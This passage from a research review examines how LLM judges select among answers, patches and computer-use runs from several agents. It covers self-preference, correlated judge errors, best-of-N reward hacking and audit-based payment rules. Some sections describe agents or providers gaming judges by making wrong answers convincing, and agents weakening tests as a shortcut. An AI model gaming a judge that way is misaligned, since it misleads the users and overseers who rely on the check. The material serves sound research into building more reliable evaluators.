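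Judges accepted more wrong answers when the answers resembled their own. Among the strongest models, judging helped most when the judge came from another family, less when it came from the same family, and hardly at all when a model judged itself. Self-preference is only part of the reason. Qwen3 models already checked their work in 96% of their answers, so a second check by the same model could catch few additional errors.

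However, using a judge from a different model family doesn't make up for the judge being less capable. In Hu's test on programming problems, a judge from the agent's own family helped more than a smaller judge from another family.

### Missing knowledge

A judge that can't answer a question has to rely on how plausible each response looks. The control group in the table above shows this effect without any self-preference. When the two large judges had failed a question about an academic subject, they chose another model's wrong answer over a right one more than 40% of the time. When the small Qwen2.5 3B had failed a mathematics problem, it did so about half the time, no better than guessing.

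Lu and colleagues found that models that answered more questions correctly also tended to judge answers more accurately. Judges helped most on mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles, where answers are easier to check, and less on questions about science, social science and everyday facts. Answers that require professional judgment can also be hard to check. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that a language model's grades on the written part of a Polish legal qualifying exam differed substantially from those of human examiners.

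A judge can still be useful on questions it cannot answer, as Llama was on the MATH problems in LLM-PeerReview. *Hard2Verify* (2025) asked three models to check each step of their own solutions to advanced mathematics problems. The models judged steps correctly more often than they wrote correct steps. This is a low standard, since a model that approved every step would have been right exactly as often as its steps were, but exceeding it means that the models caught some of their own errors.

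The best remedy is to supply what the judge lacks, such as the reference answers that helped most of Subramanian's decision models perform as well as reasoning judges. When no stronger model exists, people have to provide the answers. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* considers the related task of measuring a model's accuracy with a few human labels and many verdicts from a judge. It proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model, no statistical correction can cut the number of human labels by more than half. With such a judge, a designer who would otherwise need 1,000 human-graded answers to measure a leading agent would still need at least 500.

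### Shared errors among judges

Several judges can vote on which response is best, and if their mistakes were independent, most would cancel out. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested this with nine models from seven families. For the main questions, the models judged how two statements relate, such as whether one follows from the other, and the most common label from 100 people counted as correct.

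The effective number of votes expresses how much the judges' errors overlap. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

The formula comes from survey sampling. Averaging k independent errors of equal variance divides the variance by k, so nine independent judges count as nine votes. If the errors are correlated, the variance shrinks by a smaller factor. This factor is the effective number of votes, and it falls to one when the errors are perfectly correlated.

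On the first set of questions, ρ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding another nine judges with the same correlation would raise this only to 2.4, and adding more could never raise it above 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

| Questions | Effective votes | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (relation between statements) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
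| SNLI (relation between statements) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI (better of two explanations) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench (better of two responses) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The last column is a demanding standard because nobody could have identified the best judge without the answer key. Many of the statements are ambiguous, and some "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people did not share. But RewardBench has more definite answers, and judges' errors on it overlapped just as much.

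Agreement among the judges was also weaker evidence that an answer was correct than it seemed. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI questions and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

Using judges from different companies did little to help. Models from the same family had only slightly more correlated errors than models from different families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias for formatting, but it raised the correlation between judges' errors to 0.456 and cut the panel's accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 69.2%. Estimating each judge's errors with the Dawid-Skene method did no better than a plain vote on three of the four sets and gained 0.8 points on the fourth, AlphaNLI.

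Larger panels have the same limit. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used 32 judges for the same three types of question about statements and explanations. By the same measure, the panel was worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes.

Small models also misjudge answers. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) had models of up to 14 billion parameters decide whether answers were correct, with a reference answer to consult. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and juries of three added only 0.06 percentage points. When the judges debated and revised their verdicts, accuracy fell in every setup tested.

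Judges built in different ways can also err together. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language models. On the verdicts where Jev was most confident but disagreed with the human label, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with an expected 50.3% if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Some of the overlap may reflect standards that differ from people's, since Jev and the language models all gave lower ratings than people did on most of the rating tasks.

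A second judge can only help where it is right and the first is wrong, so the overlap limits what a cascade of judges can achieve. Passing Jev's uncertain verdicts to one of these language models beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with the confidence cutoff chosen using the human labels.

### When a mixed panel helps

An early study by Verga and colleagues in 2024 found that panels of smaller models from different companies did better than a single large judge. Kohli points out that the study compared panels with the average judge, which is easier to beat than the best one. A panel can beat its average judge and still do worse than its best one, even if the judges' errors are independent. Suppose three judges choose between two answers and are right 90%, 70% and 70% of the time. Their majority is right 86.8% of the time, which is well above their average of 76.7% but below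 the best judge. Three independent judges who are each right 80% of the time would reach 89.6% by majority, which is better than any of them alone.

A panel therefore helps most when its members are about equally accurate and make different mistakes, or when the designer can't tell which one is best. Even then the gain may be small, as it was for LLM-PeerReview's four judges.

Li, Yu and Li show that replacing strong judges that duplicate one another can improve a panel. They started with the five or seven most accurate judges and swapped out at most two. The judges they removed ranked among the top six for accuracy, while the replacements ranked 15th or lower. Accuracy rose in all eight tests, by 0.10 to 1.10 points. A separate measure of the panel's diversity, which compares its answers with the full spread of human opinion, rose by 25–56%.

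Finding such swaps requires labelled questions, and a search through many combinations can turn up one that did well by luck. A designer should compare the new panel with both the old panel and its best judge on questions that weren't used in the search.

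## Do more candidate answers always help?

A larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer, but each extra candidate is also another chance for the judge to score a bad answer too highly and choose it.

### The highest of many noisy scores

Suppose the answers to a question vary in quality, and the judge's scores follow quality imperfectly. Measure both in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread, above or below the average answer. If quality and score are jointly normal with correlation ρ, an answer that scores s standard deviations above average has an expected quality of ρs. The winner has the highest of n scores, so

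expected quality of the winner = ρ × m(n)

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1).

m(n) is 1.16 for 5 answers and 1.87 for 20. With ρ at 0.5, the winner is 0.58 standard deviations better than average in a pool of 5 and 0.93 better in a pool of 20. If quality is scored out of 100 with a standard deviation of 10 points, those gains are 5.8 and 9.3 points. Using a judge with a correlation of 0.8 would give the same 9.3-point gain with only 5 answers.

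In the pool of 20, the winning answer's score is 1.87 standard deviations above average, twice as far above average as its expected quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) connects this gap to the winner's curse, the tendency of auction winners to have overestimated the prize.

An oracle would gain the full m(n), so ρ is also the share of the possible gain that the selector captures. The results in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) fit this well. Best-of-N means collecting N responses and returning the one with the highest score. In the study, five judges scored four responses to each of about 500 prompts. For each judge, the table shows how well its scores correlated with reference ratings among responses to the same prompt, and what share of the possible gain over a random choice it captured.

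| Judge | Correlation within a prompt | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The correlation between a selector's scores and the reference ratings must be measured among responses to the same prompt. In Landesberg's main test, on 5,000 prompts, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings overall but 0.27 within a prompt, and choosing by those scores captured 21% of the possible gain. Much of the overall correlation came from recognising which prompts had better responses, which doesn't help a selector choose among responses to the same prompt.

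### Rare large errors

Under the normal model, extra answers always help, though each adds less than the one before. That changes if the judge is occasionally very wrong. Suppose the judge above, with ρ = 0.5, also gives one answer in 100 a perfect score regardless of quality. Whenever the pool contains such an answer, the judge picks it, and its expected quality is only average.

| Answers | Chance of at least one false perfect score | Winner's quality without these errors | Winner's quality with them |
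|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.25 | 0.46 |
| 500 | 99% | 1.52 | 0.01 |

With 500 answers, the selector does no better than a random choice. An ordinary accuracy test could miss the problem, because 99% of the scores are as good as before.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) work out which kinds of error cause this. They assume that quality has an upper limit and that the score equals quality plus an independent error. If the errors are normally distributed, selection keeps improving as the pool grows. If they follow a Laplace distribution, where large errors are more common, the gain levels off. If very large errors are more common still, the winner's expected quality eventually falls back to the average. When bad answers have the most variable errors, even normally distributed errors can make the winner worse than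 a random choice.

They found few such failures in real pools of up to 32 responses, all of them in programming. In a separate test, four reward models scored 256 answers to each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. When given both the problem and the answer, none of the reward models showed a statistically clear decline as the number of candidates grew. When given only the answer, one did best with 4 candidates and was 6 percentage points worse with 256.

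Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the best-scoring right answer and the best-scoring wrong one. Right answers usually have a higher average score, which matters most in small pools. Wrong answers often have more widely spread scores, which matters more in large ones. For normal scores, the wrong answers catch up at roughly

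n* = exp(gap in averages² / (2 × gap in standard deviations²))

When scores have a standard deviation of 1 for right answers and 2 for wrong ones, n* is about 90 if right answers average 3 points higher than wrong ones, and about 7 if they average 2 points higher.

The researchers tested this on 2,878 problem-model pairs, with 10,000 responses for each. With a small Skywork reward model scoring the candidates, overall accuracy rose from 32.6% with 32 candidates to 37.3% with 8,192. On the subset where the researchers identified reward hacking, meaning that choosing by score eventually made the results worse, accuracy fell from 15.8% to 3.7%. That fall is so large partly because the subset was selected for decline, but it shows that average accuracy can rise even when a larger pool makes results worse on some questions.

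### The limit set by false acceptances

Some selectors use a check that only accepts or rejects each answer, then return one of the accepted answers at random. Suppose 30% of answers are right, and the check accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 27 right and 14 wrong, so about 66% of the accepted answers (27/41) are right. Collecting more answers makes the check less likely to reject all of them, but it doesn't change the share of accepted answers that are right.

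Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact chance of returning a right answer from n independent candidates:

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n)

Here a is the chance that an answer is both right and accepted (0.27), and s is the chance that it is accepted, whether right or wrong (0.41). The first factor is the 66% limit, and the second is the chance that at least one answer is accepted.

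The limit depends on how strict the check is. The last column below is for a stricter check that accepts 60% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones.

| Answers | At least one is right | Returns a right answer, original check | Returns a right answer, stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 18% |
| 5 | 83% | 61% | 59% |
| 10 | 97% | 66% | 76% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 66% | 83% |

The stricter check is worse with five answers because it often rejects them all. With 20, rejecting some right answers does less harm, and the check's lower rate of false acceptances matters more.

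Real questions differ in difficulty, which makes the average misleading. If only 5% of the answers to a hard question are right, only 19% of those the original check accepts are right. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found that the more attempts a model needed before an answer passed, the more likely that answer was to be wrong. A long run of rejections suggests that the question is hard, so the answer that finally passes deserves more suspicion.

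*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured how a faulty check affects answer selection on 512 grade-school math problems, with 32 candidate answers to each. Selecting answers with a perfect check scored 77.2%. Reversing 10% of the check's verdicts lowered the score to 53.1%, and reversing 30% lowered it to 28.7%. Reversing half made the check useless, and the score fell to 21.1%. Relative to that baseline, reversing 10% of the verdicts removed over 40% of the gain from a perfect check.

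### What larger pools achieved

Adding candidates can keep improving the selected answer when the judge has good criteria. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two small models answer 400 open-ended questions about medicine and science. On a 100-point scale, the answers judges selected scored an average of 7.8 points higher than a single response with 4 candidates and 17.2 points higher with 40. The gain with 40 candidates was 2.2 times the gain with 4, close to the 2.1 times that the formula for normally distributed scores predicts.

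However, the judges read each question's rubric, the list of criteria that the final grader also used. Most selectors don't have one. The models were also small, with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, so their answers had more room for improvement than those of leading agents would.

In other tests, accuracy levelled off or fell as more candidate answers were added. On MATH, Iyengar reports that the accuracy of a majority vote among a small Llama model's answers stayed near 43%, even as the share of problems with at least one right answer reached 98%. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that ordinary best-of-N selection improved at first and then got worse. Subtracting a penalty from the scores of unusual answers, which the reward model is less likely to judge well, prevented the decline.

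Another remedy is to rely less on the single highest score. In *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026), a majority vote among 128 responses, weighted by their scores, was more than 10 percentage points more accurate than returning the top-scoring response. A single overrated response wins such a vote only if its score exceeds the total for each competing answer. A selector can also choose at random while favouring higher scores, but *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that this helped only modestly when choosing among 75 candidate actions for a robot.

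### Adding judges as well as answers

Averaging several judges' scores doesn't remove the errors they share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, study what happens as the selector searches a larger pool for the highest average. If v bounds the variance of the averaged error and large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, the winner's score overstates its quality by an average of at most

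√(2v × ln n)

apart from any error that affects every answer to the question equally. Five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 reduce this bound by 23% compared with one judge. Going from 5 answers to 20 raises it by 36%, which more than cancels the reduction.

If all the judges overrate the same answer by the same amount, their scores match exactly. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation using only the judges' scores can detect this error, so the designer needs outside evidence, such as verified answers.

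In one test, a small model produced 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Averaging the scores from five judges greatly reduced the overstatement of the winning answer's score, but raised accuracy by only 2.8 points compared with the average single judge. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores was clearly more accurate than a plain average. The model solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so these results may not apply to stronger agents.

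Iyengar compared one randomly chosen judge with a majority of nine judge calls. On GPQA, nine calls raised accuracy by 4.8 points with 64 candidates. On MATH-500, they made almost no difference, because a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight available judges.

### How many agents to ask

Most declines in these studies appear only with dozens or hundreds of answers, far more than a typical pool of commercial agents would supply. But the formulas assume that every answer is drawn at random from the same source, while agents differ from one another. If the judge consistently overrates one agent's mistakes, that agent's wrong answers can repeatedly be selected over better ones, even in a pool of five.

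Graded queries can show how many candidate answers are worth collecting. Iyengar's planning method uses a small graded sample to decide how many answers to collect, from which models, and how much to spend on checking them. Across several tests, some version of the method came within 0.8 points of the best plan in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. Gui and colleagues warn against assuming that accuracy will keep rising with pools larger than those tested.

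### When agents compete to be selected

Agents may also adapt to the selector over time. If the selector pays or ranks providers by how often their answers win, it rewards whatever leads the judge to choose an answer, which may differ from what helps the user.

Suppose a provider earns one cent for each answer that passes the original check above. With 30 right answers out of 100, it earns 41 cents. If it improves the agent until 50 answers are right, the check accepts 45 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and the provider earns 55 cents. It could also earn 55 cents without improving accuracy, by making wrong answers convincing enough that the check accepts 40% of them instead of 20%. The check would then accept 27 right answers and 28 wrong ones. The first change raises the share of accepted answers that are right from 66% to 82%, while the second lowers it to 49%. Under this payment rule,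 the provider profits more from making wrong answers convincing if that costs less than improving accuracy.

Providers can cause this without intending to. If they train their agents on answers that won, the training data will include answers the selector chose by mistake. Providers could also manipulate judges deliberately, and the temptation grows as winning becomes more valuable.

A fixed check can also become less reliable as agents improve, even without competition. Iyengar found that a standard set of programming tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from the early model Vicuna-7B, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. Reward models showed a similar pattern, with 16 of 19 accepting more wrong answers from the stronger of two models. The pattern disappeared when Iyengar adjusted the passing score separately for each model. A selector can make the same adjustment if it records which agent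 wrote each answer and has graded examples from each agent.

Payment can also depend on later checks. If the system audits a share p of winning answers and charges a penalty F for each wrong one it finds, a wrong winner earns on average

fee − p × F

With a one-cent fee and audits of 5% of winning answers, a 20-cent penalty reduces the expected profit from a wrong winner to zero. The provider in the example above would then expect to earn 45 cents by improving accuracy, but only 27 cents by making wrong answers more convincing. A higher penalty would make wrong winners unprofitable on average, which would give agents a reason to decline questions they can't answer.

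This rule works only if the audit is more reliable than the selector. An auditor that missed the same mistakes as the selector would pay providers for them, and one that often rejected right answers would penalise good agents. An independent check costs more than another call to the judge, but auditing only a random sample limits that cost. The graded answers can also show when the selector needs recalibration.

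## Does it work for agents that write code or take actions?

A coding agent's response is usually a patch, a set of edits to a program's files. A selector can test a patch by running the edited program, which gives it better evidence than it has for most answers. But patches are harder to compare than short answers. They can be hundreds of lines long, and two correct ones may fix a bug in different places and share no text. An agent that takes actions produces an even longer response, consisting of a finished task, such as a corrected spreadsheet, and a record of the dozens of clicks that led to it.

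Most of the evidence on patches comes from SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks from Python projects. A patch counts as correct if it passes hidden tests that the original program failed and doesn't break any that the program passed. A selector can't use these tests, so it has to write its own or find other evidence.

### Tests that separate the patches

*TestGRAD* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) chooses among patches from six agents on the benchmark's public leaderboard. A test is useful for this only if some patches pass it and others fail, so TestGRAD searches for such a test in up to eight rounds.

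1. The system runs the current tests on every patch.
2. If all the patches get the same results, a language model edits the tests. It can read the project's existing tests to learn how they work, write new ones, correct outdated expected values and delete obsolete tests.
3. If the edited tests still don't separate the patches, the system stores the failed attempt. It then shows the model any steps that recur in at least two failed attempts, so that the model tries something else.
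4. Once a test separates the patches, a checker with a fresh context uses the result to choose one.

On a bug in Sphinx, a program that builds documentation, the model's first three tests all checked the text of warning messages, and every patch got the same result. The model then tested the structure of the table of contents, and the patches got different results. Such a test shows only that the patches behave differently, so the checker still has to work out which behaviour is right.

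The researchers added the agents one at a time, starting with Live-SWE-agent, which solves 79.2% of the tasks on its own. The last column below, calculated from their figures, covers only the contested tasks, where some patches are right and others wrong.

| Agents | All patches right | Random choice | TestGRAD | Oracle | TestGRAD on contested tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.2% | 79.2% | 79.2% | 79.2% | – |
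| 2 | 76.8% | 79.8% | 81.2% | 82.8% | 73% |
| 3 | 74.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% | 83.4% | 75% |
| 4 | 70.2% | 79.2% | 84.2% | 87.0% | 83% |
| 5 | 68.4% | 79.1% | 83.8% | 88.0% | 79% |
| 6 | 66.8% | 78.7% | 83.4% | 88.0% | 78% |

Accuracy was highest with four agents, at 5.0 points above Live-SWE-agent. It fell slightly with the addition of the fifth and sixth agents, which were weaker. The drop was only four tasks, but He and colleagues saw the same pattern with all three language models they used to edit the tests.

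The gain over the best single agent may be smaller than 5.0 points. With two agents, both were right on 76.8% of the tasks and at least one was right on 82.8%. Those two figures must add up to the sum of the agents' individual scores, so if the first agent scored 79.2%, the second, Sonar's, scored 80.4%. If that is correct, the gain over the best single agent is 3.8 points.

Judges that read the four agents' patches without running them scored 78.6–79.2%, no better than choosing at random. The judges were MiniMax-M2.7, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, so a stronger model might do better. Two earlier selectors that generate tests scored 79.8–80.6%.

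Running tests does not guarantee a gain either. Without the repeated rounds, TestGRAD scored 75.0%, worse than choosing at random. Returning the patch that passed the most tests scored 80.8%. This method can pick the wrong patch because an incorrect patch can pass many weak tests and a correct one can fail an outdated test.

### How far to trust generated tests

A generated test can require something the user never asked for. *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the web server Caddy, which failed to start when its settings listed several default addresses. A test written by GPT-5.6 Sol also required an error message when the list was empty. The bug report did not mention this requirement, and it caused the test to reject a correct patch. The same test accepted a wrong patch because it did not check the order of the addresses, which the official tests check.

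The researchers had 12 coding agents write tests for 619 tasks, then ran the tests on 82,579 patches. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests did best overall. They rejected 88.57% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 5's tests were more balanced, rejecting 85.91% of the wrong patches and accepting 66.76% of the correct ones.

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests reproduced the original bug and classified every patch correctly on only 9.21% of the tasks. That standard is much stricter than a selector needs, since each task averaged about 134 patches. The researchers had also removed tasks for which agents could easily write tests.

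The low acceptance rate matters most when few patches are correct. If three of four patches are correct, tests that reject half of the correct ones will usually still leave at least one correct patch. If only one is correct, the tests will reject it about half the time, and the system may then return a wrong patch that happened to pass.

### Combining patches without running them

*A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes PatchFusion, which looks for edits that several agents made independently and can combine them into a patch that no agent wrote. It runs no tests and calls no language model.

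In one of its successes, PatchFusion fixed a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. A command that opens a database shell erased settings that the shell should have inherited. The fix required two edits, one where Django prepares the settings and one where it launches the shell. All six agents' patches failed, but each edit appeared in three of them. PatchFusion combined the two edits, and the resulting patch passed the hidden tests.

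The method has four steps.

1. It merges identical patches and records how many agents submitted each one.
2. It groups patches that change the same files and use similar names in the code. It ranks the groups by how many agents support them, how many versions they contain, how similar those versions are and how few files they touch.
3. From the top group, it picks a patch that has strong support and resembles the others.
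4. It splits the patches into small edits, keeps those that recur in at least two patches, and removes unsupported ones from the chosen patch. It can also join supported edits from up to three parts of the program. If the new version fails a set of fixed checks, such as a limit on its length, the system keeps the original patch.

Yang and colleagues compared PatchFusion with other selectors on patches from six leaderboard agents.

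| Method | Tasks solved, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes a new patch from the candidates | 317 |
| Most common identical patch | 384 |
| Random choice | 388 |
| Most common identical patch, after running the project's regression tests | 392 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro chooses a patch | 396 |
| Best single agent | 396 |
| Patch most similar to the others | 403 |
| PatchFusion without step 4 | 421 |
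| PatchFusion | 426 |
| Oracle | 443 |

Most of the gain comes from choosing well, since combining edits added only five tasks. PatchFusion solved 41 tasks that the best agent had failed, and failed 11 that the best agent had solved. The paper's abstract describes the 41 as tasks that no single agent solved, but PatchFusion was compared only with the best agent. The decision takes about 3 milliseconds, while the researchers estimate that running the regression tests on every patch takes more than six minutes per task.

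DeepSeek did much worse when it wrote a patch than when it chose one. Of its 500 patches, 96 could not be applied to the code they were supposed to change. On 92 tasks, including some of those 96, it wrote a new patch that failed even though one of the candidates was correct.

PatchFusion also led on two other sets of problems. It solved 236 of 300 tasks in several programming languages, compared with 218 for the best single model. On 371 Java bugs with ten patches each from one model, it produced 87 patches that passed the available tests. The selector that ran regression tests produced 84, so it almost caught up with PatchFusion.

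These results are impressive for a method that only compares text, but the rules are complicated and most of them matter. For example, removing one of the measures used in step 3 cut the score from 426 to 405. Yang and colleagues fixed the numerical settings before the evaluation, but they had no separate problems for developing the rules. Patches from newer agents would be a good test of whether the rules generalize. PatchFusion also relies on agreement between agents, so it is likely to keep a wrong edit that several of them make.

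PatchFusion's 85.2% can't be compared directly with TestGRAD's 83.4% for six agents, because the two pools share only four agents. Nobody has yet published a test of both on the same patches.

### Repeated runs of one agent

Selection also helps with repeated attempts by one agent, as it did with GPT-5.4 nano. Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Kozuchi Agent*, ran an agent built on the open model Qwen3.5-27B eight times per task. Each run produced a patch and two kinds of tests: some to reveal the reported bug and others to check that nothing else had broken. The system then applied every run's tests to every patch. The score of patch i is the average, over all the runs j, of

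0.3 × B(i, j) + 0.7 × R(i, j)

where B and R are the shares of run j's bug tests and regression tests that the patch passes. Regression tests get more weight because the researchers expected the bug tests to be less reliable.

The runs solved 67.7% of the tasks on average, the selected patches solved 74.8%, and an oracle would have solved 81.6%. Without the exchange of tests, when each patch was checked only against tests from its own run, selection reached only an estimated 69.2%, probably because a patch and tests from the same run can be based on the same misunderstanding of the bug.

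However, the tests often failed to separate the best patches. On 304 of 495 tasks, at least two different patches tied for the top score, and the system returned the shortest of them. A baseline that the paper describes as ordering the patches by size solved 72.4% of the tasks, so much of the gain may come from a preference for short patches.

A checklist can replace the tests. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore each project and write a list of requirements, each weighted from 1 to 3. The requirements covered the scope of the edits, the request, behaviour when the program runs, and shortcuts such as weakening the project's tests. GPT-5 then marked each requirement as met or not, without running the patch. The patch's score was the total weight of the requirements it met divided by the total weight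 of all requirements.

With 16 patches per task from Qwen3-Coder-30B, choosing by checklist solved 54.2% of tasks, compared with 39.6% for choosing at random. Judging the patches without a checklist solved 50.2%, and running tests that Claude had written solved 49.0%. The comparison leaves out the obvious alternative of having Claude fix the bug. On the leaderboard that Bahrami and colleagues analysed, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 74.8% of the same tasks.

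| Method | Pool | Reference | Selected | Oracle | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TestGRAD | 4 agents | 79.2% | 84.2% | 87.0% | 64% |
| PatchFusion | 6 agents | 79.2% | 85.2% | 88.6% | 64% |
| Agentic Rubrics | 16 runs of one agent | 39.6% | 54.2% | 65.6% | 56% |
| Kozuchi | 8 runs of one agent | 67.7% | 74.8% | 81.6% | 51% |

TestGRAD is compared with Live-SWE-agent, PatchFusion with the best single agent, and the other two with the average run. If Sonar scored 80.4%, as calculated above, it was the best agent in TestGRAD's pool, and TestGRAD closed 58% of the gap between Sonar and the oracle. Neither study with a mixed pool ran its best agent four or six times and selected among those attempts, so extra attempts may explain some of their gain.

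### Choosing among finished tasks

*Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison for agents that operate a computer with a mouse and keyboard. The tasks came from OSWorld, a set of everyday jobs on a Linux desktop, such as editing documents and changing settings.

A run can include a hundred steps, and most of what appears on screen is irrelevant, so a model compares the screenshots from before and after each step and writes down what changed. For mouse actions, it also gets an enlarged view of where the action landed, because agents sometimes miss a button without detecting the mistake. The judge reads the descriptions of all the runs together, along with the first and last screenshots, and chooses one run. With ten runs per task, this method scored 60.2%, compared with 56.0% when the judge got only screenshots.

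The researchers also compared pools that always contained four runs.

| Four runs | Selected | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.5% | 74.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.9% | 74.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 | 70.6% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.6% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.4% | 80.5% |

Compared with four runs of Claude, mixing GPT-5 with Claude raised the oracle score by 4.6 points but the selected score by only 1.7 points, or about six tasks. Using all four models gave the highest oracle score but a lower selected score than Claude alone, probably because GPT-5 Mini was much weaker than the others.

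In a separate test with ten GPT-5 runs, the judge picked a successful run on 78.4% of the contested tasks, about the same as TestGRAD. The researchers then reviewed the judge's 35 apparent mistakes and decided that 23 were acceptable choices, which raised the figure to 92.8%. They don't report reviewing the choices the benchmark had marked as correct, so the higher figure may be too high.

### Selection in coding tools

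Some coding tools can already choose among agents' results. Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, added automatic judging in version 2.2, released in December 2025. When several agents worked on the same task, a judge waited for all of them to finish, then recommended one result and explained why. According to a Cursor employee, the judge examines the logic of each solution and explores the codebase to check it, but doesn't specifically consider the amount of code, its style or the cost. Cursor's announcement included no figures on how often the judge was right.

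The feature has since changed. In Cursor 3, from April 2026, a command called /best-of-n gives the same task to several models, each with its own copy of the project. Cursor now says the judge comments on the results so that the user can pick one.

Voratiq, which makes open-source software for running several coding agents and selecting the best result, has published a record of 211 tasks and 18 agents. People decided which patch to merge. They merged the top-ranked agent's patch 24% of the time and a patch from one of the seven top-ranked agents 91% of the time.

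Voratiq has a stake in this finding, and the 24% is weak evidence against relying on one agent. People normally merge only one patch per task, so the top agent could have written an acceptable patch nearly every time and still not have been chosen for most tasks. If seven equally good agents solved every task, each would be chosen about 14% of the time. Voratiq also did not test running the top agent several times. Because people made the choices, the record shows how useful a varied pool can be to a careful reviewer, but not how well an automatic judge would choose from it.

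### Actions that can happen only once

Five agents can each write a patch, but they shouldn't each send the same email or buy the same ticket. A system that selects among actions has to compare them before they take effect, or make sure it can undo them.

One way to choose between actions is to try each on a copy of the computer. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) describes a setup where a model proposes several next actions. The system tries each one in its own copy of a virtual machine (a simulated computer), and can let the agent continue for a few more steps. A judge compares the results, and the system carries out only the first action of the winning attempt on the main machine.

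Copying a whole machine is slow if an agent has to do it often. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a file system that copies a file only when an agent changes it. Creating a separate workspace takes about 0.3 milliseconds, even for a project with 10,000 files. The system locks the original files while the agents work. By default, it accepts the first agent to succeed, adds that agent's changes to the original files, and discards the other agents' changes. The researchers' software can also wait for all the agents to finish and keep the result with the highest score.

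Giving each agent its own copy of the environment doesn't prevent effects outside that copy. If an agent clicks "buy" in a copied browser, the shop still receives a real order. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues warn that agents on separate machines can also interfere with one another through a shared email account, online storage or shopping cart. For example, one agent might empty a cart that another has just filled. The paper's results don't fully measure this problem because the tests followed the common practice of leaving out eight OSWorld tasks that need a Google Drive account.

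Wang and Zheng suggest holding back messages to the outside world until the system has chosen a winner, but they have not built this. The approach would suit email, since each agent can write a draft and the system can send the best one. It would work less well when the next step depends on a reply. For example, an agent that has to book a hotel to match a flight can't continue until the airline confirms the seat.

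Agents can also submit plans, and one agent can then carry out the best plan. This avoids duplicate actions, but the judge has to predict whether a plan will work instead of looking at the outcome. A Cursor user complained that /best-of-n doesn't support the editor's planning mode, saying that comparing plans was often the most valuable part of making several attempts.

A system can also choose one step at a time, which suits tasks where most steps are easy to reverse. It can then ask for the user's approval before the few that aren't, such as a payment. But a judge that sees only the next step may commit the agent to a poor route. On OSWorld, an earlier system that chose among single steps scored 63.4% with GPT-5, while one that chose among ten complete runs scored 69.9%. The two systems used different agents, which may explain some of the difference.

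### Conversations with several agents

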